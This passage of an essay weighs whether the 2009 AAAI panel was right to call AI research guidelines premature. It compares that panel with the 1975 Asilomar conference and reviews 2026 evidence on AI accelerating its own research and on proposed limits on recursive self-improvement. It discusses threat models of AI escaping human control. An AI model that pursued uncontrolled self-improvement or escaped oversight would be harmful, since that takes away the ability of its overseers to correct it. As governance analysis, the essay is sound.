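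The AI panel was more closed than the biologists' conference. In 1975 journalists attended, and lawyers told the participants that they might be liable if their research harmed anyone. This frightened many of them and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. The AI panel met in private and, as Wallach and Allen pointed out, without anyone from machine ethics. Its subgroup on ethical and legal questions did see value in involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, but these were also experts rather than members of the public. For the public, the panel planned only outreach and education.

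The best reply to Blue and Hogan is that experts began the process in 1975 but did not control its outcome. NIH took sixteen months to turn the recommendations into guidelines. Its committees discussed them at public meetings, and it consulted advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. The guidelines were stricter than the biologists' proposals. Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further and set up a review board of mostly non-scientists to oversee local research. The biologists also had a good claim to speak first, since the conference was about laboratory safety. Blue and Hogan accept that publicly funded scientists led the conference and that it dealt with risks the experts understood.

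This reply would have been less convincing for AI guidelines in 2009. AI researchers understood their own programs, but they had no comparable knowledge of how people might lose control of machines that nobody had built. Companies already employed some of the leading researchers, including Horvitz, so researchers could not cite public funding as evidence of the field's independence. And if the panel had written guidelines, there would have been no equivalent of NIH to hold public meetings on them and make them stricter.

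## Whether it was too early for guidelines

Most of the panellists probably thought research guidelines premature, which can mean any of three things:

- The danger is too unlikely to justify the cost of a rule.
- The danger is so distant that people will have time to deal with it later.
- Nobody understands the danger well enough to write a rule that would reduce it.

Different evidence would overturn each of these reasons for waiting. A panellist who thought an intelligence explosion too unlikely would need grounds for expecting rapid improvement once machines could do AI research. Faster progress in AI would not provide those grounds, because machines might reach human ability and then improve only slowly. Faster progress would matter much more to a panellist who accepted the danger but thought it distant, as would learning that rules take longer to agree than people assume. A panellist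 who didn't know what to put in the rules would need a way to recognise dangerous research and a precaution that works.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) presented the proposals in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as a continuation of the AAAI panel's work. They argued that the chance of AI surpassing people at most mental tasks need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. They also doubted that anyone could be confident the chance was negligible, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

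This argument is a stronger case for research than for rules. Stopping people from working is a greater sacrifice than funding a few grants, so a rule that does this needs a more likely or more serious harm to justify it. A panellist could accept everything Russell and his co-authors wrote and still want only more research, which is what the panel recommended.

### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson argued for waiting in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He expected AI to become a large part of the world and eventually deserve serious effort. But he said people would know more about its problems later, and would have more resources to spend on them if they saved now. He asked his interviewers to imagine asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought it makes sense to build up a field only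 shortly before people need it, and that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs.

Hanson also thought that early warnings could backfire. If people hear for years about a danger that has not arrived, they may dismiss warnings as scaremongering when it does.

Hanson allowed one exception, the case where AI arrives suddenly, in one place, and then moves too fast for anyone to influence. People would then have to prepare beforehand without knowing how long they had. If the average wait were 200 years and there were no signs of when AI would arrive, the chance of arrival would be half a percent each year, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to act on. If progress comes in many small steps, people can judge roughly how far they have to go, and the chance of a surprise next year is much smaller. He thought small steps more likely because most innovation has happened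 that way.

His case for waiting therefore depends on a forecast of how AI will arrive. It was a good reason to delay for panellists who expected gradual progress, but not for McAllester, who took seriously the possibility of a chain reaction within a few decades.

### The case for starting early

Paul Berg, who had organised the biologists' 1975 meeting, was more worried about waiting too long. He told The New York Times in 2009 that scientists should engage the public before the two sides become "entrenched". He said this had happened in the debate over genetically modified food, where "people talk right past each other".

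The later history of biotechnology partly supports Berg. Blue and Hogan describe a workshop held 25 years after the 1975 conference, at which participants agreed that the original model no longer suited new technologies. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Yet opinion polarised even though the biologists had acted early, probably because the 1975 rules dealt with laboratory safety while many of the later objections were commercial and ethical. Berg's warning therefore supports early and broad public discussion, which the AI panel could have begun without writing guidelines, more than it supports early rules on research.

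In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a more general reason for starting early. A technology is easiest to change while it is new, but people don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they do, companies have invested in it and users depend on it, so change is slow and expensive.

Collingridge's argument is also a reason for caution about early rules, because the people who write them know the least. He called the problem a dilemma and preferred decisions that people can easily correct. For AI in 2009, that would have favoured a standing committee, which could review risky projects and revise its criteria, over a list of forbidden experiments.

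### How much warning is enough

Waiting is safe only if people have enough warning to agree on rules and apply them. The panel's shortest estimate put human-level AI 20 years away, in 2029. The biologists went from their letter asking for a moratorium to federal guidelines in about two years. If AI researchers could have worked as fast, they could have waited until 2027 to begin.

Two years is optimistic for drafting rules for AI, a larger field with no single funder to enforce them. AI also had no moratorium, so the danger could have grown while people drafted the rules. If the rules took ten years, work would have had to start in 2019 to finish by 2029. A panellist who expected human-level AI in a thousand years had no reason to start on either date.

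These calculations assume that people knew the forecast date in advance. Nobody did, so the risk of starting later depends on whether people would see the danger coming. In Hanson's example of a sudden arrival, AI has a half-percent chance of arriving each year, so the chance that it arrives during drafting is about 1% if drafting takes two years and about 5% if it takes ten. Starting later doesn't reduce either figure, and each year of delay adds about half a percentage point. If progress is gradual and visible, starting later adds much less risk.

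### Opinion after 2009

In his later slides, Selman reported that about five years after the panel "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds about how distant the prospect was, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main cause was that machine perception had begun to work. For decades, researchers had developed methods of planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would tell the machine what was around it. Selman recalled that even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, had driven "blind". Once machines could see and hear, researchers could use those methods.

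According to Selman, nobody had predicted the advances that came from deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed far more data and computing power, and many researchers had moved on to other things. This weakens the panel's judgement of how far off human-level AI was, which rested partly on the projects then under way. But it also supports waiting, since guidelines written around the leading methods of 2009 might well have overlooked deep learning. Selman saw no consensus on what to do, even among the researchers who now thought human-level AI was approaching.

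Not everyone on the 2009 panel became more worried. Horvitz went on to design Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which launched in December 2014 and convenes a new panel about every five years. Five of the 17 people who wrote its first report, in 2016, had been on the AAAI panel: Etzioni, Kraus, Parkes, Tambe and Stone, who chaired the 2016 group. Horvitz later quoted the report's conclusion that there was "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". According to the report, nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future.

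The word "imminent" limits that conclusion to the near future, so it is compatible with Selman's account. A researcher can think human-level AI is approaching and still expect it to take decades. The 2016 authors thought it misguided to regulate AI in general, because "AI isn't one thing", but wrote that it was "not too soon" to debate how people should share its economic benefits.

The study struggled to keep up with AI from the start. Grosz and Stone recalled that its organisers had expected to spend several years preparing the first report. Within months they had to compress the schedule because AI was entering daily life so fast, and they ended up with a less diverse panel than they wanted. In 2018 Grosz and Stone wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". Eight years later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that general-purpose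 models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, including Anthropic.

### The 2017 principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its own conference at Asilomar, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. Under one of them, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

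The 2017 principles included a guideline on self-improving machines, a subject the AAAI panel had considered. Thousands of people and organisations signed the principles, so many of them evidently did not think it too early for such a rule. But the principles were voluntary, as Blue and Hogan point out, and the one on self-improving machines names no measures and nobody to check on them. A company that signed the principles could not tell from the text whether it was already breaking them, whereas the 1976 guidelines for genetic research had specified which level of containment an experiment needed.

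The institute itself seems to have been disappointed with the results. When it called for a six-month pause in 2023, it cited another of the principles, on planning for advanced AI with due care, and complained that this planning was not happening.

### The 2009 premises in 2026

One of the panel's premises was that no existing project could lead to AI that improves itself. That is no longer true. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised its findings: capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the process Good described.)

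The estimate is rough, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the figure. But even the low end would contradict the 2009 premise that nobody was doing anything of the kind.

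The panel's view that progress was slow is also out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a skilled person would need for tasks that AI models complete half the time. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow a hundredfold in two years, the time it took the biologists to get their guidelines, and would exceed a year of full-time work.

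People disagree about whether the trend will continue and how much it matters. A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, but research also takes judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the forecast lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, full automation of AI research is further off than the trend suggests, though hardly as far off as most of the panel supposed.

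In 2009 the warnings had come from outsiders, but by July 2026 they were coming from the people in charge of the research. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) saw "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", a comparison McAllester had made and Dietterich had rejected in 2015. In 2019 Hanson had told interviewers that he would be very surprised to hear any broadly experienced AI researcher say the field was almost there.

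The likelihood of an intelligence explosion remains an open question. In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) wrote that METR's findings on Anthropic had made him much more confident that AI would soon automate its own research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He divided the process into three steps: more capable AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. He now thought the first step was much stronger than before. He was less sure of the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow everything down. He called an explosion "far from inevitable".

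### What rules would say now

The third sense of "premature", that nobody knows what to write, has held up longest. *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not propose a rule. Hanson was right that people would know more about AI later, but seventeen years of progress in AI had not produced a way to control its pace. Somebody has to work on that separately, and the panel could have recommended doing so in 2009 without knowing what an advanced AI system would look like.

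Amodei made a similar point about policy in his June essay, admitting that early rules had been hard to design because nobody knew what form AI's effects would take. Safety advocates had settled for measures that keep options open, such as transparency laws. In September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could catch up.

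Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then outlined a law in November. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside the companies, and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), citing Axios, adds that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government might be able to block training or releases.

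This proposal identifies a specific activity for a rule to cover, which the 2009 panel lacked. A company knows when it starts using a new model to build the next. However, the 90-day wait is shorter than one doubling on METR's measure, which may be long enough to test a model but not to work out what to do if it fails. The rule would also work only as well as the tests, and METR's own researchers say AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure.

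David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape regulation to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would have to follow the rules but might also benefit if they held back its competitors. But companies can capture a timely rule as easily as an early one, so the charge doesn't show that the rules are premature. Sacks came closer to arguing that in September, when he suggested in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears about AI were overblown and "becoming a panic". This implies that the danger is too unlikely to justify the rules, and the evidence on that is still divided.

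His alternative was product liability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Companies would be liable for the harm their products cause but would not need official approval beforehand. This avoids having to write detailed rules for a danger that people don't understand. Liability suits harms that courts can remedy afterwards, but it is much less useful against an irreversible loss of control.

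The time needed to agree on rules now looks like the bigger problem. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year", and Amodei expects that Congress can take several years to act. Companies can move faster, and Anthropic has already let outside evaluators in, but the employees who signed the July statement wrote that competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, the panel's shortest estimate, legislation that takes more than about two years will come too late.
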